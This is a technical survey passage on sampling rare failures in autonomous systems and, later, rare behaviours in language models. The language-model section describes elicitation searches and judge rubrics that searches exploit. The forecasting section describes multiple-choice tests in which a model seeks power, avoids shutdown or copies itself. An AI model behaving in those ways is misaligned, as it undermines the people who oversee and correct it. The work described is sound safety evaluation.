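*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* includes a test of an F-16's autopilot in which noise affects six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, so a sequence has 1,200 numbers. By Neal's rule for independent variables, random-walk Metropolis needs 40 times as many updates for 1,200 variables as for the arena's 30. Randomly changing all 1,200 can also easily break up the pattern that caused a failure, such as a series of errors in the same direction.

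When failures are rare, almost every sequence is safe, so the target distribution has to give near misses more weight than other safe sequences to guide the chain towards failures. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can then reach them quickly if the simulator is differentiable, but many simulators aren't.

Plain random runs avoid these problems but need enormous numbers. If a system fails once in a million runs, a million runs yield one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they yield none. To estimate a failure probability $p$ with a relative standard error $\epsilon$, a tester needs about

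$$N\approx\frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

runs. For a 10% error at one in a million, that is 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run per second. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in round numbers: a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ takes $10^{r+2}$ runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution $q$, the proposal, which makes failures common. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

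$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho(x_i)\le r],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A failure that is 1,000 times as common under the proposal as in reality counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a run has only one disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when the disturbance exceeds 4.75. This happens about once in a million runs. If the tester shifts the distribution so that it is centred on 4.75, about half of the runs fail. Each failure has a weight of at most about 1/80,000, and averaging the weights over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, gives an estimate of about one in a million. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 540 runs this way, compared with 100 million when sampling from the original distribution.

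The ideal proposal is the failure distribution. Every weight would then equal $\mu$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester can't calculate those weights without knowing $\mu$, so in practice the tester looks for a proposal close to the failure distribution.

Importance sampling gets much harder with long sequences, because the weight is a product with one factor for each time step. Suppose a proposal needlessly shifts every disturbance by a tenth of a standard deviation. This multiplies the average squared weight, and roughly the number of runs needed, by 2.7 with 100 disturbances and by about 160,000 with 1,200.

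*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* trains a neural network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the system's current state. For a balancing pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. One small network can therefore describe failures in both directions, without a separate distribution for each time step. On four simulated systems, the method gave more accurate estimates of failure probability than plain simulation runs and other importance samplers.

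### A ladder of easier thresholds

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 for calculating the transmission of particles, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. A typical version works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 sequences from the prior and run the system on each.
2. Set a threshold that the least safe 100 runs meet.
3. Discard the other 900 sequences and replace them with copies of those 100.
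4. Change the copies with several Metropolis steps, rejecting any change that takes a run back above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a stricter threshold, until the threshold reaches actual failure.

Each rung of the ladder has a probability of about 10%, which is easy to estimate. If $L_0,\dots,L_K$ are the thresholds, starting with one that every run meets, the probability of failure is the product

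$$\mu=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(\rho(x)\le L_k \mid \rho(x)\le L_{k-1}\big).$$

A failure rate of one in a million takes six rungs, since $0.1^6$ is a millionth. At every rung, the chains start from sequences that already meet the threshold, so they no longer have to find the failures from far away.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to test neural networks, including a small one that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that this network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed eight of them.

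At each rung, Webb and colleagues moved each of 10,000 inputs by 1,000 Metropolis steps. For a mistake that occurs once in a million inputs, their method needs about 60 million runs of the network, not far below the 100 million that plain sampling needs for a 10% error. The difference is much larger for rarer mistakes. For one that occurs once in ten billion inputs, ten rungs take about 100 million runs, while plain sampling would need a trillion for the same error.

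If a network can't make the mistake at all, the sequence of intermediate levels never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. They warn that this can miss mistakes that are too rare to happen by chance but that an attacker could still find.

A driving simulator is far too slow for 60 million runs. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, started with only 450 situations when they tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and included five other vehicles. 426 numbers described each situation: four for the weather, 18 for starting positions and speeds, and 404 for part of a neural network that drove the other vehicles. A run counted as a failure if two vehicles came within 0.1 seconds of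 colliding at their current velocities.

OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. For events rarer than one in 1,000, splitting gave estimates with less variance than the same number of plain runs, by up to a factor of ten. For more common events, plain runs were better. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalising flow on the failures. This neural network can generate samples and calculate the probability density of each, so it can serve as a proposal for importance sampling. Importance sampling with the flow reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. They checked the estimates against about 160,000 plain runs, which would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about a quarter.

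The failures formed four groups, which differed in weather (sun or rain) and in the gap between the vehicles' speeds. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning software didn't account for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would have missed the problem. However, the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes.

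In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so that gradients can guide the chains. They tested this on a simulated rocket landing, with 100 numbers describing the wind. The safer of two designs missed the landing pad 23 times in a million. With at most 100,000 runs, their method could determine whether this rate was above the limit of ten in a million, but plain sampling could not.

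They also found a case where ordinary splitting is less accurate than plain runs. Other researchers had proved that a controller always drives a toy car up a hill well enough when the car starts at rest. With tiny random starting speeds, it fell short 16 times in a million. These failures form a thin, irregular region that the Metropolis steps have trouble exploring, so splitting had a relative mean-square error of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for plain runs and 0.09 for the new method.

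Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, mentioned using both splitting and MCMC. They named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

### A generator that learns to produce failures

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which a group at Stanford University published in 2024, trains a diffusion model to generate the disturbances. The training is a loop:

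1. Draw disturbance sequences from the prior, run the system on each, and record the robustness.
2. Train the diffusion model on these sequences, so that it learns which disturbances go with which robustness.
3. Ask the model for new sequences whose robustness lies between the current threshold and failure.
4. Run the system on them and record what robustness they really have.
5. Tighten the threshold to one that the least safe 30% or 50% of the new runs meet, and retrain the model on the least safe sequences collected so far. Return to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

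DiFS uses gradients only through the diffusion model it trains. Each run of the system under test produces one number, which labels the sequence and determines whether it stays in the training data. DiFS therefore works with any simulator the tester can run.

The paper compares DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the least safe runs. All the methods used the same number of runs, at most 100,000 per system. The paper checks the results against 1,000 real failures of each system, collected by plain sampling. For a lunar lander with 400 disturbances, collecting these failures took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

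| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 numbers) | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
| F-16 (1,200 numbers) | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

Coverage here is the share of real failures with at least one generated sample close by. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than DiFS did, but nearly always in the same way.

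DiFS may still produce the different kinds of failure in the wrong proportions. Splitting checks every change against the prior $p(x)$ at every rung, whereas DiFS draws from the prior only at the start and then trains its model on that model's own samples. If the model slightly favours one kind of failure in one round, nothing corrects this in the next. A high coverage score wouldn't rule this out, because one nearby sample counts as much as a hundred.

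### Four roads into an intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts in the same way. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended it to different starting positions and speeds in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. In their simulation, a car approaches an intersection from the south with noisy readings of another car, which can come from any of the four roads. They trained a separate model for each road and spent three weeks on plain runs for comparison.

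| Road of the other car | Failures per million plain runs | Generated samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.34% | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 0.90 |

The benefit varied greatly by road. For the south road, failures were about 150,000 times as common among the generated samples as in plain runs, which had produced 1,028 failures in 707 million runs. For the north road, failures became only about six times as common, after 90 hours of training. The group set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates in plain runs don't describe a real car.

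In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried a single model for all four roads. Failures from the north road soon dominated the training data, and the model missed those from the other roads.

Even a perfect sampler would have returned mostly failures from the north. If the other car is equally likely to come from each road, 87% of all failures involve the north road and only about one in 600 involves the south. A tester who wants to see every kind of failure therefore has to divide the problem. The roads were an obvious way to do that here, but a tester who doesn't know in advance that two kinds of failure exist can't train a separate model for each.

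The same paper shows that a sampler can produce failures more often while covering less of their range. The diffusion model needs 1,000 steps to generate a sample, so the group trained a faster model to imitate it in one step. This cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For the north road, the share of samples that failed rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

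*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) trains a joint model of environments and trajectories, because a failure may occur only when both are unusual.

### A commercial truck

Most of these tests use simple driving programs written for research, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a commercial system for self-driving trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). The group included engineers from Torc Robotics. In their simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

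In 2,000 plain runs, the commercial system had no collisions, while a standard research model of a driver collided in 40.1%. Warner and colleagues then trained two searches on the commercial system, with about 1,000 runs each. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, at a computing cost, excluding training, of about two cents per collision. DiFS caused one in 3.1%, or nine runs, at about 52 cents per collision on the same basis, but its collisions needed much more probable noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

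They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data, to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They found that the noise sequences fell into three groups, and turned each group back into a typical sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these three sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so an engineer could study them instead of all 300.

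However, the three groups may partly reflect the search method. Adaptive stress testing tends to find similar failures, and its sequences included an unnecessary shift to the right before the collision, which the paper attributes to the way the search is rewarded. Nine DiFS collisions are too few to show whether a more varied sample would form the same groups.

Warner and colleagues chose the worst noise a sensor may have while still meeting its specification, rather than measuring a real sensor's noise. They argue that any sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. Their argument covers the size of the errors but not how they are related over time. The simulated errors are independent from one moment to the next, so a long series of errors to the left is extremely improbable, but a slightly misaligned camera could produce one. Warner and colleagues report that a collision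 in this scenario requires a leftward bias, so a real sensor with smaller errors could be more dangerous than the simulated one.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

The 94.6% and 3.1% in the truck study measure how well the searches work, not how often the truck fails. Despite the paper's title, neither search reweights its collisions to estimate a probability, so the only evidence about the failure rate comes from the 2,000 plain runs. Those runs produced no collisions, which is compatible with any rate up to about one in 670.

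A sampler can be good at finding varied failures but bad at estimating how often failures occur, or the reverse. Suppose a car can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million, so the true failure rate is one in a million. A proposal produces the first kind of failure in nearly every run and the second in one run in 100,000. After 1,000 runs, the tester will probably have almost 1,000 failures, all of the first kind, and the importance sampling estimate will be about half the true rate.

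If one failure of the second kind turns up, its weight is 0.05, because it is 20 times as common under the proposal as in reality. Averaged over 1,000 runs, that weight adds 50 in a million to the estimate, making it about 50 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but few individual estimates are close. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem. An estimate can collapse if the proposal undersamples some of the failures that matter, even when it produces many more failures overall.

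Importance sampling also requires the proposal's density to calculate each weight. A normalising flow gives this density directly, but calculating it for a diffusion model takes a lot of extra work, and the intersection and truck studies don't include this calculation. Splitting produces both an estimate and a collection of failures, but the collection can only include kinds of failure that survived every intermediate level. A failure that looks safe until the last moment is likely to be dropped early. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for systems that fail in several ways.

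Estimates of how often systems fail are useful for choosing between them. Sinha and colleagues compared two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car and had almost the same average score, 903 and 899. In two million plain runs of each, the network with the higher average did disastrously in about 25 runs per million, and the other in about 9.5. A collection of crashes from each network wouldn't have revealed this difference in failure rate.

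But an estimate of the failure rate is much more sensitive to errors in the prior than a collection of failures is. In the example with one disturbance, suppose the real noise is 10% larger than the tester assumed. The failure threshold is then 4.32 standard deviations away instead of 4.75, and the failure rate is about eight in a million instead of one. The failures would look almost the same, since most would still be disturbances just above the threshold.

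## Can language models be examined in the same way?

The formula for behaviour sampling applies to language models almost unchanged. The input is a prompt $x$, the output is a reply $y$, and the tester supplies a rule $B$ that equals 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The prior $p(x)$ is how often each prompt occurs. Language models usually generate their replies partly at random, so the likelihood is the probability that a reply to $x$ shows the behaviour:

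$$p(x\mid B=1)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e(x),\qquad e(x)=P\big(B(y)=1\mid x\big).$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call $e(x)$ the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. As with the swerving car, a common prompt that sometimes leads to the behaviour can outweigh a rare one that always does.

The formula suits language models better than it suits classifiers or robots in one respect, because $e(x)$ is a real probability and the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance. The posterior is each prompt's share of the conversations in which the behaviour occurs.

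### Why text is harder to sample

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about $10^{140}$ possible prompts of 30 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A Markov chain can replace one token at a time, but the intermediate prompts between two sensible questions are usually nonsense with a very low prior probability. Changing a single word can also reverse the meaning of a prompt.

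Because the replies are random, each step requires many of them. If $e(x)$ is 1%, estimating it to within 10% of its true value takes about 10,000 replies. The program could instead keep the reply as part of the chain's state, as RoCUS does with a controller's random numbers, and generate one new reply for each proposed prompt. It would then reject at least 99% of proposals to move to a prompt where $e(x)$ is 1%. Many researchers avoid the problem by making the model always choose its most probable token, but then the audit can miss behaviour that users see only occasionally.

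Someone also has to decide whether a reply shows the behaviour. A program can count swear words, but recognising bad advice usually takes a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and applies a written rubric. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) found in *WeirdChat* that automated searches often exploit gaps in the rubric. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people label the transcripts the searches found, and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with the labels. A posterior sampler would have the same problem, because when real examples are rare, even a few false positives can make up most of the samples.

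Finally, the prior is hard to obtain. Only the company that runs a model can see what its users type.

### Early samplers

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, borrowed a technique from psychology in which a participant's choices drive the chain. They gave GPT-4 two colours, written as numbers, and asked which one better matched a word such as "strawberry". The chosen colour became the chain's current state, and the program proposed a change to it. The chain samples the colours that the model associates with the word, provided that the model picks a new colour $x'$ over the current colour $x$ with probability

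$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x')+p(x)}.$$

The study ran four chains of 500 steps for each of six objects and compared the results with colours chosen by people. For five objects, the chains' colours were closer to people's choices than the colours GPT-4 gave when asked directly. But the distances were still between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The method also depends on the assumption about how the model chooses. If GPT-4 always picked the better match, the chain would settle near a single best colour.

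This experiment explores what a model associates with a word, not which prompts cause a behaviour. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, did sample a behaviour, but they searched the model's replies rather than prompts. They fixed the prompt as the opening words of a children's story and looked for toxic continuations from a model with only 33 million parameters. A classifier scored the finished stories. To guide the writing of each story, they trained "twist functions", which estimate how promising an unfinished story is. The program writes many stories in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Drawing stories at random could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one that the classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. With trained twist functions, the program needed far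 fewer stories to produce samples close to the exact distribution of such stories.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did sample prompts. They wanted to know how often a small model's most probable next token would be a particular rare one. One of their methods uses Metropolis-Hastings to draw prompts from

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

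where $M_t(x)$ is the model's raw score for the target token and $T$ controls how much that score matters. Prompts get partial credit for raising the score even if another token still wins, much as near misses do in Bayes-TrEx. The program picks a position in the prompt at random and uses the model's gradient to propose a replacement token. It then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the target token would win on ordinary draws from the prior.

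Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the probabilities of the target tokens, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The Metropolis-Hastings method did best on the larger models, and a simpler importance sampler that treats each position separately did best on the smaller ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But their largest model had only four layers, and the prompts were random strings, such as Spanish word fragments drawn independently.

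Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens, searches through text often find no prompt that produces them and so give an estimate of zero. They instead search among activations, the numbers inside the network just before it scores the next token. Activations vary continuously, so a chain can take small steps, and multilevel splitting can lead it towards the rare output. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the other. However, it gives the tester a probability but no example prompt to read, and some of the activations may not correspond to any prompt.

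### Training a model to write the prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced the chain with a trained language model, the investigator. They ran the target model on a large set of prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the target's reply. They then trained it further, rewarding prompts that made the desired reply more probable. The investigator tended to settle on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence, so in later rounds they penalised prompts similar to those it had already found.

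The full training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1 H+\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(x)\big],$$

where $p_m$ is the target model's probability, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the prompts are. The last term favours prompts that the target finds natural. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best possible investigator draws prompts exactly from the posterior, with the target's own idea of natural text as the prior.

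In an experiment on ordinary web text, however, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. The objective is then highest for a distribution proportional to

$$p_m(y\mid x)^{1/0.6}\;p_m(x)^{0.1/0.6}.$$

If two prompts work equally well but one is 1,000 times less natural, the true posterior gives it a thousandth of the other's weight, while here it gets about a third. The investigator's prompts are therefore much better evidence of what can cause a reply than of what usually would.

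Li and colleagues tested hallucination by having the investigator look for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, support common misconceptions. The investigator succeeded within 25 attempts for 85% of the 3,600 targets. It succeeded 81% of the time on 3,804 descriptions of odd behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual, such as having intrusive thoughts. An investigator trained only to predict prompts from replies, the stage closest to plain posterior sampling, already reached 82% and 76% on these two tests.

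These percentages measure the search, not how often the model hallucinates. Llama-3.1 8B also judged its own replies, so as the judge it may have repeated the mistakes it was supposed to detect. In one of the published hallucinations, the prompt's writer says they have been bitten by a vampire and the model describes the transformation, which a person might consider playing along with a story rather than hallucinating.

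### Forecasting without a sampler

Jones and colleagues keep the prior and the elicitation probability, but they extrapolate from a few hundred prompts instead of sampling from the posterior. They measure $e(x)$ on each prompt, convert it to the score $-\log(-\log e(x))$, and take the ten highest scores. If the upper tail of the score distribution has a common mathematical form, these ten lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts.

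One test used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and then answered multiple-choice questions under them. One of the two answers to each question involved the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast, where no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability above 0.5.

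The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also gives a number rather than examples, so a developer may learn that some prompt will probably cause trouble without learning which one.

Measuring $e(x)$ takes many replies when $e(x)$ is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. On a set of harmful requests, its estimates from 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 replies without importance sampling.

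### A chain that needs only replies

The closest match to the method of Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS is RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Because text is discrete, RARETRAP varies a short list of normally distributed numbers instead of the text itself, just as Bayes-TrEx does to avoid varying pixels directly. A fixed formula turns these numbers into a point for each position in the prompt. Another, openly available model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the program uses these lists to replace each point with the nearest token. It then sends the resulting text to the model under test.

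Eshra and colleagues combined Metropolis-Hastings with multilevel splitting to reach rare behaviour. They measured the length and repetitiveness of replies, since runaway replies waste computing time. The method produced unusually long and unusually repetitive replies in ten open models, and unusually long ones in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needed as few as 200 runs.

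The weakness is the prior, because nothing in its formula makes neighbouring tokens form a sentence, so the prompts may not resemble anything a user would type. The estimated probabilities also changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different model to define the prompts. They advise using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict rates in use.

### How close do the samples come?

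Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested samplers against exact answers in *PosteriorBench*. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts, then searched the billion replies for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins. The replies that showed a behaviour were exact posterior samples.

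They then measured how well methods that need less compute reproduced those samples. Prompting the model with written instructions that encourage the behaviour took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on real examples overtook prompting after about a million runs, most of which were spent finding the examples. None of the earlier training methods they tried, including the twist functions of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, clearly beat this simple fine-tuning.

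On one task, the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and about one reply in 18,000 contained a particular swear word. In the published examples, the original model's reply is a fairly ordinary explanation that includes the swear word, while the model with added instructions produced an insulting outburst. The instructed model's swearing replies were typically about 90 billion times as probable under that model as under the original. Replies had up to 50 tokens, and over 50 tokens an average error of a factor of 1.7 per token is enough to produce this mismatch.

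Every method did worse on two behaviours that needed a judge model, one of which was falsely claiming to have a body. The replies tested for these behaviours could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so the errors could build up over more tokens.

### Which parts carry over

| Work | What the program varies | Parts of the scheme it keeps | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Colours in a question | The Markov chain | Replies only |
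| Zhao and colleagues (toxic stories) | Replies | Prior and likelihood, applied to replies | Token probabilities |
| Wu and Hilton | Token strings | Prior, a smoothed likelihood and the chain | Token scores and gradients |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Splitting, with a prior fitted to activations | Internal activations |
| Li and colleagues | Prompts | Likelihood and a weakened prior | Probabilities of chosen replies |
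| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Prior and likelihood | Token probabilities or many replies |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | An artificial prior, a behaviour score and the chain | Replies only |

The behaviour function carries over best, as long as people check the judge. WeirdChat used a behaviour function alone, and its searches found over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open models, including a DeepSeek model that replied in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues also estimated each pattern's elicitation probability, which is how often it occurs when the model gets the same kind of prompt again. These probabilities ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. The catalogue has no prior, so it can't show which of the patterns users are most likely to meet.

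A developer can sample from that prior by drawing real conversations at random from its records. OpenAI reports using AI judges to review millions of real conversations. Keeping only the sampled conversations that a judge says show the behaviour gives exact posterior samples of the prompts, apart from the judge's mistakes, without running a Markov chain. But this yields few examples of rare behaviour, and a new model has no conversations to review.

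The Markov chain transfers least well to language models. None of these studies uses one to sample realistic prompts for a large model. Xun and colleagues suggest having a language model simulate the user, which would provide a prior over realistic prompts, and then sampling prompts and replies together. But they tested only fixed prompts, and even for these no method was both efficient and accurate.

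## How can one tell what the sampler has missed?

A Markov chain can produce thousands of good examples of a behaviour and still miss half of the situations that cause it. Suppose $x$ is the strength of a side wind, positive from the left and negative from the right, with a standard normal distribution. The wind pushes a robot $x^2$ off course, and the tester looks for a deviation of 9 with a tolerance of 0.5. The weight of each wind is

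$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x^2-9)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right).$$

This has two equal peaks, at about 2.98 and −2.98, so half of the samples should have wind from one side and half from the other. The weight at zero is about $10^{68}$ times lower than at the peaks.

A random-walk chain with typical steps of 0.1 can't get across. From 2.98, it accepts a proposed move to 2.7 about once in 150 tries and a move to 2.5 about once in a million, while it always accepts a move back towards the peak. Jumping straight to the other side would take a step 60 times the typical size.

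The tester sees nothing wrong, because the deviation settles at around 8.9 and varies by about 0.5, as it would in a correct set of samples. But all the sampled winds come from the same side, so the tester may conclude that the robot has no trouble with wind from the other side.

Zhou and colleagues used traces of this kind, which plot the behaviour value at every step, to judge whether their chains had run long enough. They published traces for the straightest paths of the dynamical system and the RRT planner, and for the learned arm's shortest reaches. The values settle quickly, and the researchers conclude that 10,000 steps were more than enough. The traces show that the chains reached the requested behaviour, but not that they visited every kind of obstacle layout that produces it.

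The published obstacle maps are better evidence. The dynamical system and RRT work the same way on both sides of the arena's diagonal, so a layout and its mirror image should be equally common among the samples, and the maps are indeed mostly symmetrical. A chain stuck on one side would have produced a lopsided map. The same check would reveal the missing winds. However, a map can also look symmetrical if the chain has missed both a layout and its mirror image.

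### Comparing several chains

The simplest remedy is to run more chains from different starting points. In the wind example, a chain that starts at a random draw from the prior is equally likely to end up on either side. Four chains all end up on the same side one time in eight, and ten chains one time in 512. Zhou and colleagues used restarts this way to confirm the imitation network's bias to the left. But if only 5% of chains end up in a certain kind of situation, four chains will all miss it 81% of the time, and twenty will all miss it 36% of the time.

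The usual measure of whether chains agree is $\hat R$ ("R-hat"). Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, write it as

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{B+W}{W}},$$

where $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. If all the chains have the same average, $\hat R$ is 1. With two chains on each side of the wind example, $\hat R$ is about 1 for the deviation but about 40 for the wind itself. The tester therefore has to calculate it for the inputs as well as the behaviour.

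*The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) reports the same pattern for eight chains run on a distribution with two peaks. $\hat R$ was 5.7 for the coordinate on which the peaks differ and 1.000 for the one they share. The paper's method calculates $\hat R$ for every pair of chains and links the pairs that agree, which groups together the chains that explored the same region. Five chains found one peak and three found the other, although the peaks had equal weight. The number of chains in a group therefore doesn't show how common the situations in its region are.

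A chain with no links may have found a rare kind of situation, or it may not have settled yet. If the tester can rule out the second explanation, the share of chains that are alone in their region is roughly the chance that one more chain would find a new region. For example, if 3 chains out of 20 are alone, that chance is about 15%. This estimate comes from the Good–Turing rule, which biologists use when looking for undiscovered species.

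Comparing inputs can also cause false alarms. The fifteen points that create the arena's obstacles are interchangeable, so there are about 1.3 trillion ways to number them without changing the layout. Two chains can sample the same distribution of layouts but differ in where they place point 7. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of how a drug spreads through the body, where swapping two compartments leaves the predicted concentrations unchanged. $\hat R$ was between 8 and 18 for the rates of exchange with those compartments, although both groups of chains predicted the same concentrations. In the arena, it would be better to compare quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as how often an obstacle covers each part of the floor.

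Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from diverse starting points and requiring an $\hat R$ below 1.01, rather than the older threshold of 1.1. Their version of $\hat R$ splits each chain in half, replaces the values with their ranks, and also compares the chains by how far their values lie from the median. It detects problems that the older version misses, such as one chain having only a third of the variance of the others. They add that the new version can also miss problems.

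Modern graphics processors can run thousands of chains at once, so each chain can be short. Margossian and colleagues point out that $\hat R$ may then stay high even after the chains have converged, because the average of a short chain is noisy. They start groups of chains, each group from a single point, and compare the group averages. But averaging over more chains doesn't remove the bias left by too short a burn-in.

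### How much is a chain worth?

Because neighbouring samples in a chain are similar, statisticians measure its worth by the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally precisely. For a chain of $N$ samples it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between samples $t$ steps apart. If the correlation is 0.99 after one step and keeps shrinking by 1% per step, the denominator is 199, and 5,000 samples are worth only about 25 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total of at least 400 across all chains.

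The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated and can be far too high if a chain is stuck. In the wind example, a single chain may have a large effective sample size for the deviation, but it estimates that 100% of the dangerous winds come from one side when the true share is 50%. One independent draw would give an estimate of 0% or 100%, which is just as far off, so the whole chain is no more informative about this share than one draw.

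Vehtari and colleagues' version of the effective sample size also uses the differences between chains. If the chains are stuck in separate modes, it falls to roughly the number of modes they have found, but it doesn't fall in this way if they are all stuck in the same mode. Margossian and colleagues therefore advise testers to establish convergence before interpreting the effective sample size.

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, demonstrates the problem by running four chains on a distribution made of two equal, well-separated bell curves. All four chains started in the same curve and stayed there for 20,000 steps, missing half of the distribution. In 30 repetitions, $\hat R$ never exceeded 1.0023 and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858, so the chains passed both checks every time.

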